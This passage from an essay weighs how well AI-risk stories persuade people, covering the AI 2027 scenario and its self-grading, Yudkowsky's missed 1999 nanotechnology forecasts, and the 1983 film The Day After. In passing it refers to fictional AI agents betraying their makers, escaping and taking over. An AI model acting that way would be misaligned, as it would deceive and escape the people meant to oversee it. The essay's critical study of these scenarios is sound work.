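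Vice-President J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had interviewed earlier. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on while America stopped. The scenario describes a race with China, so a reader can conclude either that the race is the problem or that America should win it. A detailed warning can evidently reach a senior politician, but he may not draw the writers' conclusion from it.

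Critics challenged the dates in *AI 2027*. Titotal, the physicist who investigated "diamondoid bacteria", examined the forecasting model behind them and argued that one version assumed progress would accelerate so sharply that superhuman AI arrived soon almost regardless of the starting point. A month-by-month story can make such a model look more precise than it is. By the conjunction rule, the scenario's exact sequence of events is very unlikely even if its general direction is right. Alexander admires *AI 2027* for being boring, but boring details lower a scenario's probability just as exciting ones do, and readers have less reason to notice them.

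In February 2026 the group published a grading of its own predictions for 2025. It estimated that progress on the measures it could quantify had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, and it judged most of its other predictions to be on schedule. In one clear miss, it had predicted that AI would score 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, when the best real score was about 75%. If the 65% pace held, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. That date comes from simple division, whereas in the scenario progress speeds up once AI does the research.

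The group deserves credit for grading its predictions in public, though it did the grading itself. The grading also covers only the least controversial part of the story. Test scores and company revenues from 2025 are evidence of how well the team understood the pace of AI progress, but not of whether the fourth agent would betray anyone. Readers impressed by the early chapters may also trust the account of the takeover without noticing that it hasn't been tested yet.

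### When the date passes

Critics remember predictions that named a date and failed. In a Guardian review of *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* says he predicted that nanotechnology would suddenly emerge and kill everyone by that year.

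In titotal's quotation, Yudkowsky expected the technology to arrive by 2010, but what he wrote at the time is less clear-cut. In *Major Technologies*, a post to an email list, Yudkowsky (1999) expected "a major storm within the next 15 years" unless somebody made a quick breakthrough in AI. His reply later that day, *Re: Major Technologies*, included an earlier passage in which he called nanotechnology a wild card that could "stay unplayed or enter the game at any time". He also wrote there that its first uses would be entirely destructive and that someone would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. *The Plan to Singularity* named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. When he announced that plan in January 2000, he gave 2010 as the target date for the arrival of superhuman AI, not nanotechnology.

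The reviewers thus seem to have combined a date for the technology with a separate expectation about what it would do. Their wording is imprecise, but the criticism is mostly fair. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, his 1999 forecasts put a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015 and the chance of extinction from it at 70% or more, but no such catastrophe occurred.

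Yudkowsky was a teenager in January 1999, and he has since asked people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That is reasonable for his opinions, but harder to grant in full when his best-known story from 2022 uses the same technology, molecular machines. An advocate can avoid prompting listeners to look up the old forecast by talking about hacked hospitals instead.

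How much the failure should count depends on why the listener believes in the danger. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) used this and other missed forecasts to argue that people shouldn't defer too much to Yudkowsky's estimates. He described his examples as cherry-picked and said they didn't show people were wrong to be alarmed. A mistake made in 1999 gives people good reason to think again if they believe in the danger because Yudkowsky says so, but it isn't evidence about whether computers are insecure, so it shouldn't affect those who were persuaded by that argument. Shariatmadari likewise thought a person can be a "serial doom-monger" and still be right.

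A forecast that comes true late is a different kind of failure. By 2010 nobody had built even a crude version of the machines Yudkowsky feared. The events of *AI 2027* have so far come in roughly the expected direction, only more slowly. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster has a good method or a poor one, and that the two kinds of forecaster do as follows (all the numbers are invented):

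| What happens | With a good method | With a poor method | Listener's trust afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The event comes on time | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| It is late, but the earlier steps are happening | 50% | 15% | 77% |
| It is late, with no sign of the earlier steps | 20% | 80% | 20% |

A forecast that is late but on course should raise her trust above its starting 50%, but only if she checks the steps. If she learns only that the deadline passed, she has to combine the last two rows, and her trust falls to about 42%. Most voters will never read a grading report, but they can see when the year in the title of *AI 2027* has passed. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the year the team thought most likely, and some members expected it to take longer. This will be hard to explain to voters once 2027 is over. An advocate can keep most of the benefit of a dated forecast by predicting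 a few near-term steps, giving a range for the rest and leaving the year out of the title.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and what happens to survivors in nearby Lawrence. About 100 million people watched, an audience large enough for pollsters to look for the film's effects. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped it would win people over, and supporters of President Reagan's arms policy feared it would.

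Researchers at George Washington University surveyed Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their political opinions. Two political scientists, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, interviewed the same people before and after. They found stronger evidence that the film and its publicity had brought nuclear war to mind than that they had changed what people wanted the government to do. Neither team could randomly assign people to watch the film, and those who skipped it still heard about it through the extensive news coverage, so comparing them with viewers could understate its effect. The results still resemble those of the experiments in which a fixed story made an issue feel closer without increasing support for a policy.

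The film had advantages that a story about AI lacks, beyond the viewers' memories of bombed cities that Trippenbach and colleagues mention. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, the missiles were already in the ground in Kansas, and no viewer needed to hear how a bomb could kill people. In the title of his review of Yudkowsky and Soares, Johnson says that AI doom isn't as visceral as nuclear war. Before it could frighten anyone, a film about Sable would have to explain what the AI wanted, how it got out and why nobody stopped it.

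On the other hand, most Americans in 1983 already believed that a nuclear war would be dreadful. They disagreed about whether a freeze or more missiles would prevent one, and the film didn't address that. Many people still doubt that an AI could take control at all, so a story about AI could change more people's beliefs if it explains convincingly how that could happen.

Reagan saw the film some weeks before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed", and that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. Like Vance with *AI 2027*, he interpreted the story in terms of a concern he already had.
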